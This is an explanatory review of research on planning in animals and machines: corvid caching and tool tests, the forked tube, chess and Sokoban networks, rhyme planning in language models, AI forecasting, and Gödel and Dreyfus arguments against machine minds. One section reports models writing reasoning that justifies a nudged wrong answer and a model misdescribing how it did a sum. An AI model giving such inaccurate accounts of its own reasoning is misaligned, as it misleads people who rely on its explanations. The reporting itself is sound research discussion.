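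*Time in mind*, a review, reports that the jays had already eaten but still stored an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment, one compartment offered peanuts in the morning and the other offered kibble (dry pet food). The jays tended to store each food in the compartment that did not offer it.

The design rules out the idea that the jays had learned from earlier rewards where to put food. But they had woken up hungry in the compartment without breakfast, so they might simply tend to store food where they have known it to be short, without thinking about the next morning. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (2021) tested Eurasian jays in a situation where this tendency and real planning would produce different patterns of storage. The birds spread their food fairly evenly, which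 supported neither explanation. According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), researchers also failed to reproduce the breakfast result with Canada jays. The two species may differ, but the original result came from only eight birds and needs more support.

Another objection is that jays evolved to store food. They could manage their stores well without any general ability to plan, so some researchers turned to tasks that birds don't face in the wild.

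### Ravens with a stone and a bottle cap

Ravens don't normally use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, taught hand-raised ravens to do both. The birds learned to get food by dropping a stone into a box or by giving a person a bottle cap (the "token"). They also learned that certain other objects were useless.

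The day after learning to use the stone, the ravens saw the box with food inside but had no stone. The experimenters took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, they offered the ravens a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the ravens chose. The token test was similar. Later versions had a delay of 17 hours or added a small treat that the birds could take from the tray and eat immediately.

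Five ravens took part, with three or four in each test. The table shows how often they chose the useful object:

| Test | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 89% | 99% |
| 17-hour delay | 94% | 100% |
| 15-minute delay, treat on the tray | 74% | 73% |
| No delay, treat on the tray | 100% | 100% |

Random choice would give 25% in the first two tests and 20% in the others, so the ravens weren't guessing. Kabadayi and Osvath also gave two arguments against habit. First, the ravens chose the useful object in all eight of their first trials, when most of them had never experienced the delay. Second, they chose it more often when they could use it at once. If they had liked the stone only for its own sake, the delay should have made no difference.

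Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf replied that the ravens might have chosen the stone and the token because these objects had repeatedly brought them food and the others never had. This could explain why a bird preferred the stone even on its first trial. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, also concluded that the study didn't demonstrate planning. Osvath himself had raised the same concern about an earlier study of chimpanzees. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, wrote that extensive training with the object to be exchanged makes it impossible to exclude associative learning. The ravens had 35 training trials with the token.

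### Lind's model

Associative learning means learning which things and actions go together, for instance that a bell precedes food. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the ravens' training and tests on a computer to find out how much of their behaviour such learning could explain. Programs that beat people at chess and Go learn in a broadly similar way.

The simulated raven has two kinds of memory. One stores a number *v* for the value of doing something with an object, such as taking the stone. The other stores a number *w* for the value of the object or situation itself. After each action, the raven updates both according to what comes next:

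change in v = α × (u + w′ − v)

change in w = α × (u + w′ − w)

Here *u* is the inborn value of what comes next, which is 6 for good food and 0 for a stone or a box, and *w′* is its learned value. The learning rate α is 0.2, so each experience closes a fifth of the gap between the old number and the new evidence. With Lind's settings, but leaving out the small cost that he gives to each action, training with the stone goes like this:

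1. On the first trial, the raven takes the stone and goes to the box. The box isn't worth anything yet, so the stone's value stays at 0. The raven then drops the stone in and gets food, which raises the value of the box to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.
2. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to a box worth 1.2. The stone's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, although nobody has ever fed the raven just for taking it. The food then raises the box to 2.16.
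3. On later trials, the box's value moves closer to that of the food, and the stone's value follows. The stone is worth about 3 after eight trials and would be worth nearly 6, as much as the food, after 35.
4. In the test, the raven chooses among the objects on the tray. The probability of taking each one is e^v for that object divided by the total of e^v for all of them. After eight training trials, *v* is about 3.15 for the stone. It is 0.33 for each useless object if the raven has tried it five times without reward.

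The probability of taking the stone is therefore

23.3 / (23.3 + 3 × 1.39) ≈ 85%

After 35 trials, the number for the token, it would be about 99%. The real ravens took the token 143 times out of 144.

The process in the second and third steps is called conditioned reinforcement. Dog trainers use it when they pair the sound of a clicker with food until the dog will work for the click. It explains why a simulated raven chooses correctly on its first test trial, since the stone gained value during training. The length of the delay hardly matters because these memories last, just as a dog remembers overnight how to give its paw. The raven also passes up the treat once the stone's value exceeds the treat's value of 2. The model does better without a delay, because every choice of the stone leads straight to food, which strengthens the preference.

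The simulated raven never represents the box coming back. The number attached to the stone reflects how well things have gone after the raven took it, but not what the reward was or when it came. The raven predicts in a very thin sense, but it doesn't plan, because planning requires representing an outcome.

Lind also ran the simulation without *w*, which made it a simpler model of habit learning. This version never learned to prefer the stone, because food never came directly after taking the stone, and it chose the treat more and more often. So Kabadayi and Osvath had good reason to reject the simplest kind of habit, but a slightly richer kind could still explain most of their results.

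The model chose the stone less often than the real ravens did, and adding the treat affected its choice of the token less. Lind also had to assume how much the birds valued each food and what they knew beforehand. He concludes only that associative learning can't be ruled out, which is fair, since a model can reproduce a raven's choices without working as the raven does.

The dispute is partly about definitions. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) defines flexible planning as, roughly, making decisions about a future one can't currently perceive, in areas where one has no inborn tendency to act that way. Lind points out that his simulated ravens meet this definition. Anyone who thinks planning requires more must add a condition about what goes on inside the animal, as Block did for intelligence.

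Lind's model didn't cover birds that store food. In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) modelled these birds by combining hunger, learning from rewards and a memory for where food is hidden. Their model reproduced the results of 28 experiments without mental time travel. Nicola Clayton had also worked on the 2007 breakfast study, and the model offered a new alternative to that study's original interpretation.

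The same doubts apply to children. A four-year-old who picks the key may have learned from experience with locked doors that keys are good to have. In *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014) compared great apes and preschool children by the same criteria and concluded that some apes show mental time travel too. A sceptic could use the same comparison to question the evidence from children, although older children can also say what they expect and why.

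### Making habit and foresight predict different things

The best way to settle such a dispute is to find a case where habit and foresight would lead to different behaviour. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made one of the two kinds repulsive to each rat, away from the lever. When the rats got the lever back, without any pellets, they pressed it less if they had been put off the food it used to produce. A stored value for pressing the lever would not have changed, because the rats hadn't pressed it since the food became repulsive. They seem to have expected a particular food, though only a few moments ahead. Researchers could similarly put ravens off the food they get for the token and see whether they still save tokens for later.

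*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) tested whether crows would choose a tool to suit a device they would use later. The research team included Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study. The crows saw a device with food in it, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. The objects included tools that had worked on other devices, so a general preference for useful tools wouldn't be enough to pick the right one. The crows tended to choose the tool that fitted the device they had just seen. This is evidence against the idea that they store a single value for each tool, but perhaps not against a model that stores a separate value for each combination of tool and device.

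### The forked tube

Redshaw and Suddendorf's forked tube tests whether someone can prepare for two possible futures at once. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it falls out of one of the two exits at random. Someone who covers only one exit will catch it about half the time, so the only way to be sure of catching it is to cover both. In their 2016 study, four-year-olds covered both exits from the start and kept doing so, while two-year-olds and great apes tended to cover only one.

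Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020) tested whether the younger children just found it hard to use both hands. Three-year-olds tended to cover both exits when rewards were certain to come out of both, but only one when a single reward could come out of either. They could clearly make the movement, so their difficulty seems to lie in preparing for alternatives. However, TuranKucuk and Kibbe (2024) point out that the task also requires thinking of the possible actions, so a child could foresee both outcomes and still fail to work out what to do.

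In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf summarise their experiments with 14 apes and monkeys. Five covered both exits at some point, but all five went back to covering one. If they had understood why two hands worked, they should have kept using both. Engelmann and others suspected that the task was unnatural for chimpanzees, so they instead gave them two pieces of food to protect from a human competitor. The chimpanzees guarded both pieces more often when they couldn't tell which one the person would try to steal. Redshaw and Suddendorf also disputed the interpretation of this result. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues replied in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals* (2024), and agreed that no straightforward test can settle whether an animal without language represents alternative possibilities.

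Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) have since tested twelve Asian elephants with the forked tube, in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* Eight covered both exits with their trunks at least once, but only one, Nammei, did so regularly. She first did it after 205 trials and then in 46% of her remaining trials alone, which looks more like gradual learning than sudden insight.

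Hope and colleagues also tested the elephants in pairs. When tested alone, Malee had covered both exits only once in 180 trials, and her partner Sanlan never had. Together they covered both in 57% of trials, and one of them got the food in 74%, a better rate than Nammei achieved alone. But each may have put its trunk under whichever exit the other had left free, so the pair could have covered both exits without either elephant thinking of more than one outcome.

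## Do machines plan ahead or only act as if they did?

Researchers have to infer a raven's or an elephant's plan from its behaviour, but with a machine they can also look for a plan inside it. Chess shows why behaviour alone may not be enough evidence.

A traditional chess program plans explicitly. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, then scores the resulting positions. Suppose one move leads to a score of +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and another leads to +1 or 0. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so the program plays the second move.

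### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to play chess without any such search. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading program that does search, evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second. The network learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move. To play, it rates every legal move in the current position and picks the one with the highest rating.

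The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the chess website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. It can't have done this by looking up positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Its training data also contained about 57 ratings for each of its parameters, so it had to find patterns that covered many positions.

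But the network only produces a number for each move. A high number means the move probably leads to a win, but doesn't show how. Lind's simulated raven also chose its stone by a stored number, and it represented no future. Ruoss and colleagues use the word "amortized" because Stockfish did the computationally intensive search in advance and the network reuses what it learned from the results. On this description, Stockfish had the foresight. Yet Stockfish never rated most of the positions the network meets in play, so the network isn't repeating Stockfish's ratings the way Block's machine repeats its programmers' replies.

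Explicit search still makes a large difference. In chess ratings, a player whose opponent is rated *d* points higher can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the available points. In a tournament between programs, the network finished 412 points below Stockfish, so it could expect about 9% of the points against its teacher. Another program, Leela Chess Zero, was 566 points stronger with search than with its move-choosing network alone. With search, it could expect to score 96% against that network.

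An impressive move doesn't show how a program found it. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another network without search that finds a famous manoeuvre in which the grandmaster Nigel Short walked his king across the board. The paper calls this "long-term planning", but the network might instead have learned to recognise positions where such a walk works.

### Later moves inside a chess network

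In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside Leela's network, again with the search switched off. From 900,000 puzzles they kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network receives only the first position and has to produce only the knight move. But if it looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's later move to h4.

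Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could test this square by square. They ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board. When they did this for the square of White's *second* move, the correct first move became much less likely, on average by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's own square, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

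Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. It does this through a single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. In puzzles with longer solutions, stopping the network from working out what the piece could do after White's second move had an effect of that size in 60% of cases. A probe could read White's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

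This is good evidence of planning, because the network's first move depends on its representation of a later one. But Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead, and followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process alternative lines and positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network's learned preferences can also override its look-ahead, so it can represent the right continuation and still play a different move.

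The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied had learned from the recorded searches of an earlier version. A network can therefore learn from another program's foresight and develop some of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest the same may have happened in the network Ruoss and colleagues trained, which is similar in design and strength, but they didn't test it.

### Routes in Sokoban

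In the computer game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without any built-in model of what its moves would lead to. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

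For each square, probes could read from the network whether the network would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These readings form routes from the boxes to the targets when drawn on the board. In some games the first route ran into an obstacle, and the network replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five turns before moving, its routes predicted its later actions more accurately, whereas a fixed list of values for each move wouldn't improve with waiting.

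For the main test, they designed levels with a short route and a long route. The network normally took the short one. They then changed its activations so that they represented the short route as one it would never use and the long route as the way to go. The intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. Some levels offered a choice of route for the player and others for a box, with 200 levels of each kind. For comparison, Bush and colleagues made random changes of similar size. The table gives the success rates for each of the network's three layers:

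| Change to the activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random changes gave erratic results, so they are only a rough baseline, but the difference is large in every case except the box's route in the first layer. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mostly examples of the network replacing a bad route with a better one.

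Lind showed that learning from rewards can imitate planning. This network shows that such learning can also produce planning, so knowing how a machine or a raven learned doesn't tell us how it chooses. However, Sokoban has fixed rules and the player can see the whole board, which makes planning much easier than it is outside games.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write the line freely and choose a rhyme only at the end, which is possible for a model that produces one token at a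 time.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end on "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The inserted word also shaped the words before it. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

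Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes.

Later studies have tested openly available models with stricter definitions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to produce both that word (forward planning) and the words that lead up to it (backward planning). Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" before it writes "is". But it would write "is" even without that representation, so there is no backward planning.

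One test of planning gives a model a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which it should continue with "an accountant". To choose between "a" and "an", the model has to have the noun ready first. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open family of models, usually got "an" right, while the two smallest versions always wrote "a". Removing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely in models that had succeeded, and strengthening them helped models that had failed. This is planning, although only one word ahead. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line far ahead to fit it.

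Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, attribute planning to models more readily. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and could change the rhyme in all of them by altering activations at the end of the first line. To check for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model finish the second line again. After "And stood for years, enduring every", it might write "trick" again, although the word "brick" was no longer in the text. The models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, even small ones.

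However, in most of these models the intervention worked well only on the last word of the first line, the word the second line has to rhyme with. Changing the activations there may change the sound the model looks back at later, without changing any plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared that word with the line break after it. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. This had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including the larger Llama-3.1-70B, although probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models. Those models seem to look back at the rhyme word as they write.

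Together, these studies suggest that many language models plan one or a few words ahead, but that only some choose a rhyme before starting the line.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, explains why finding a future word inside a model isn't enough to show that the model plans. The model may be *pre-caching*, which means doing extra work now because it will be useful later. Or it may be leaving *breadcrumbs*, which means that the work it needs for the next token also happens to help with later ones. Wu and colleagues trained models so that the computation at each token would serve only the next token. They concluded that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, did little pre-caching, but that larger models did more.

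In Gemma 2, a newer model, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that pre-cached features contributed less than other features to predictions up to five tokens ahead. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for ordinary text. How far ahead models prepare also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared for tokens much further ahead.

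### Is written reasoning the plan?

A reasoning model may write pages of working before it answers, and a coding agent may list its steps before it changes a file. If the model's later output depends on this text, the model is planning openly. But something else could determine the output, and the text could only appear to explain it.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, its reply described the method taught in schools: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had in fact used a different method. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a different process. The explanation came after the answer, so this shows only that a model can give a wrong account of its own method, as people often do.

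Reasoning written *before* an answer can also mislead. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and others, in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify it. They add that Yanda Chen and others found the same problem in newer reasoning models in 2025. Maar and colleagues regard this as another case of planning, because the model must have the answer in some form before it can write steps that lead there. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* makes the same comparison with rhymes. On this view, the written steps carry out a hidden plan to reach a particular answer and don't show how the model arrived at it.

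This can't be true of all written reasoning. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and Kambhampati and others argued in 2024 that such a system can't be doing principled reasoning on its own, since harder problems need more steps. Writing gets around this limit because a longer text lets the model do more computation and store intermediate results. The answer therefore probably depends on the written working when a problem is too long for the model to solve in one go, but if the model could have answered at once, the working is more likely to be an account written alongside the process that produced the answer.

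A researcher can check a particular case by editing a chatbot's working partway through. If the chatbot has written that the bridge's bearing has seized, the researcher could change this to say that the bearing moves freely, then let the chatbot continue. If it still recommended closing the bridge because the deck couldn't expand, that line of its working was not guiding the recommendation.

### Forecasting real events

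Results on AI forecasting have changed quickly. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus announced in *Metaculus Launches FutureEval to Track AI Forecasting Accuracy* that people still predicted real events better than AI models did. It projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had matched *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its test ForecastBench. On 5 September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

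Parity here means that the test found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, which doesn't show that they are equal. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls the recent tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Luck can also help someone win one season, although three places in the top five are harder to attribute to luck. Stories about profits are even weaker evidence, because people rarely report on traders who lost their money. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but this was the sixth-best return in the market's history.

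These systems are mostly ordinary language models with software that guides them through the research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It read 16 websites within two minutes and answered 7% after five, mainly because several unlikely things would all have to happen, including medical breakthroughs and widespread use of the resulting products. Four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, would all be met only about 6% of the time.

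An AI forecaster can also check far more records than a person has time for. Preseen's forecaster has interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. This would count as foresight by Hobbes's standard, though some critics hold that foresight needs theories as well as data.

Accurate forecasts are evidence only that these systems are good at prediction. Planning also requires another kind of knowledge. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which give the likelihood of one event if another happens, and from causal ones, which give the difference that the other event would make.

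Cities mostly close bridges that are already in trouble, so recently closed bridges may collapse more often than others. A system could predict this correctly and still wrongly advise the mayor to keep the bridge open. To plan, it has to know what effect closing the bridge would have. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts quoted in the article expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

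### Does anything support prospection?

Prospection requires representing the future *as* future, including the different ways it could turn out. Leela's network seems to meet part of this requirement, since it represents more than one continuation. The forked tube is meant to test for roughly the same ability in children and apes. But the network does this only in chess and always for the same goal.

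The rhyming experiments show how a model can plan without marking anything as future. The feature for "green" that Lindsey and colleagues inserted is active whenever the word appears, and Hanna and Ameisen report that their planning features simply represent the planned word, whether or not the model is planning. The "green" feature acts as a plan because it is active at the line break and affects what follows. That is enough for planning, but it gives no reason to think the model represents the word as one still to come.

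AI forecasters come closest to prospection in what they write. They write about 2040 as a future date, describe different ways it could turn out, and give each a probability. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Mantic says the most advanced systems now also pose their own questions about the future. All of this is behavioural evidence. Nobody in these studies looked inside a forecaster to see whether it represents a future event differently from a past or imaginary one.

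The Bischof-Köhler test is a test of whether an animal can prepare for a need it doesn't feel now. That need doesn't have to be the planner's own, since parents pack lunches for their children. So the fact that a language model never gets hungry doesn't rule out its passing the test.

A version of the spoon test could work for an agent that keeps notes between tasks. Researchers would check whether, without being told to, it saved something it didn't need for its present task but would need for a different one the next day. They could then cancel the second task. An agent saving out of habit would probably carry on, while one preparing for the next day should stop.

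## Is there anything in human thought that no computer could have?

The experiments on chess networks and chatbots test particular machines, so a better machine could always succeed where one of them fails. Some critics argue instead that people can do something no computer ever could. Searle's Chinese room argument is about meaning, while others start from mathematics, the human body, scientific discovery or consciousness.

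### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine could check every step. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct a sentence G about numbers that is true exactly when F can't prove it. If F could prove G, it could also prove that G is provable in F, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent (free of contradictions), it can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

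The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that this rules out a mechanical mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs:

1. If my mind were a computer program, some formal system F could prove exactly the truths of arithmetic that I can establish.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own sentence G.
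3. But I can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So I am not F. The same goes for any other system that someone proposes, so I am not a computer program.

The third step claims too much. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can usually prove that as well. In 2013 Lawrence Paulson had a computer check the proofs of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and Lucas gives no good reason to think that people can establish the consistency of the system that matches their own minds. Mathematicians trust simple systems, such as ordinary arithmetic, because they understand the axioms. But a system that captured everything a mathematician could ever establish might take billions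 of numbers to write down, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it contained a contradiction. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960.

Even experts get this wrong in much simpler cases. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that he took to be laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

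Lucas answered that people withdraw a contradiction once they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, including 2 + 2 = 5. But a program can also check its claims and withdraw some of them. Turing said in 1947 that a machine that has to be infallible can't be intelligent, and language models do make mistakes. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a fallible machine from stating G, or from believing it for the same reasons a mathematician does.

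The philosopher C. H. Whiteley applied Lucas's method to Lucas himself, using a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Nobody would conclude from this that the rest of us have a non-mechanical power that Lucas lacks.

In 1994 Penrose tried to avoid the problem of consistency. Suppose I came to believe that I was the formal system F. Since I trust my own reasoning, I would trust F too. I could then establish the Gödel sentence of a slightly larger system, F plus the belief that I am F, although that system was supposed to contain everything I could now establish. Penrose concluded that I can't be F. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that I *know* my own reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not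 I am a machine, so it must be rejected.

Gödel himself concluded more carefully in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about numbers that the mind can never solve. He favoured the first option but didn't claim to have proved it. Lucas and Penrose would have to rule out the second, and neither did.

### Relevance and the body

Daniel Dennett described a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot is designed to consider the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling the battery out on a wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next version is designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, and its bomb explodes while it is listing thousands of consequences to ignore.

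This is a version of the *frame problem*, and Hubert Dreyfus thought it would defeat AI. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that almost any fact can matter in some situation, so a program that follows rules needs a rule for deciding which facts matter in the current one. But that rule will also apply only in some situations, so the program needs another rule for when to use it, and so on.

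Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and because things matter to them. A thirsty person sees a glass of water as something to drink without going through the facts about it, and her hand takes the right shape before it reaches the glass. This kind of anticipation is a bodily skill, and Dreyfus didn't think anyone could turn it into a list of facts and rules. He concluded that a machine could have human intelligence only if it had something like a human body and human needs.

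Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades entering common-sense facts by hand, but it never produced a machine with ordinary common sense.

Language models have components called attention heads, which calculate, for each token, how much to draw on each earlier token. The calculation uses numbers set by training, not a list of rules about relevance. A model reading the bridge report can give a lot of weight to the seized bearing and little to the railings. This doesn't start a regress, because the model carries out the calculation without needing a further rule for when to do so.

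By the 1990s Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid the regress. But a new case resembles old ones in endlessly many ways, and he argued that a network would pick the same resemblances as people only if it shared their bodies and needs. He underestimated how much people's writing records about what matters to them. Inspectors write about rust and rarely about pigeons, so a model trained on their reports can learn what they care about without caring about anything itself. It may still make mistakes about things too obvious for anyone to write down, such as what a person can see through a transparent bag.

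Robots have also developed in a different order from the one Dreyfus expected. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, though not reliably. The model was built on a network that had already learned from images and text on the web. The robots therefore got a sense of relevance from material people had produced before they learned to move, whereas Dreyfus expected that sense to come from having a body.

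The remaining claim is that nothing matters to a computer. As the philosopher John Haugeland put it, "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." A chatbot loses nothing if the bridge falls down. But an engineer who was bored with her job and indifferent to the city could still see that the bearing was the problem, so caring doesn't seem necessary at the moment of understanding. Dreyfus could reply that she must have cared about something to become an engineer. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people learn, and machines have now learned a good deal about relevance in another way.

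Dreyfus's argument doesn't exclude all computers. A robot with a suitable body, which had to keep itself charged and undamaged, might satisfy him. Engineers may have to build such a robot, but his argument doesn't show that they can't.

### Theories that go against the evidence

In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people never would. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. After Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew in December of the same year.

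The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, use this story to argue that human foresight differs from AI prediction. They call a gap between what someone believes and what the evidence supports a *data-belief asymmetry*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems learn from past data, and their outputs reflect what is common in those data.
2. New knowledge often starts with a belief that the existing data don't support. In a letter of 1900, Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".
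3. Such a belief can lead people to a theory of causes, which tells them what experiments to run. The Wrights divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They then built a wind tunnel and found that the figures of an earlier pioneer, Otto Lilienthal, overestimated lift.
4. AI systems have no way to form such beliefs and theories, so they can't produce new knowledge in this way.

Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything people had written by then. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They say the model would therefore call Galileo's view delusional, and would be more likely to accept the astrology of the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe.

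The history fits the argument less well than it seems to. Felin and Holweg explain that the Wrights studied how birds hold their wings when they turn, obtained the records of earlier attempts and worked out why each had failed. The Wrights had better evidence than LeConte, whose point about heavy birds had little bearing on engines. Many inventors have ignored the evidence and been wrong, and Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case in which a seemingly deluded belief turned out to be true. They also admit that it is hard to tell such beliefs from real delusions in advance.

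People can also test an idea without believing it. Suppose an inventor thinks a flying machine has a 1% chance of working, but that success would be worth a thousand times the cost of trying. On average, the attempt would return ten times its cost (0.01 × 1,000), so she could reasonably try while expecting to fail. A computer whose beliefs strictly followed the evidence could make the same calculation.

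In the Galileo example, Felin and Holweg assume that a model can only repeat the majority view. Networks sometimes do more than repeat what they were trained on. The one that learned clock arithmetic replaced its memorised answers with a rule that worked for new sums. But the network trained on planetary orbits predicted them almost perfectly without finding Newton's law, so Felin and Holweg are right that good prediction need not produce a good theory. Researchers could try a version of their example by training a model only on texts from before some discovery and giving it the evidence available at the time.

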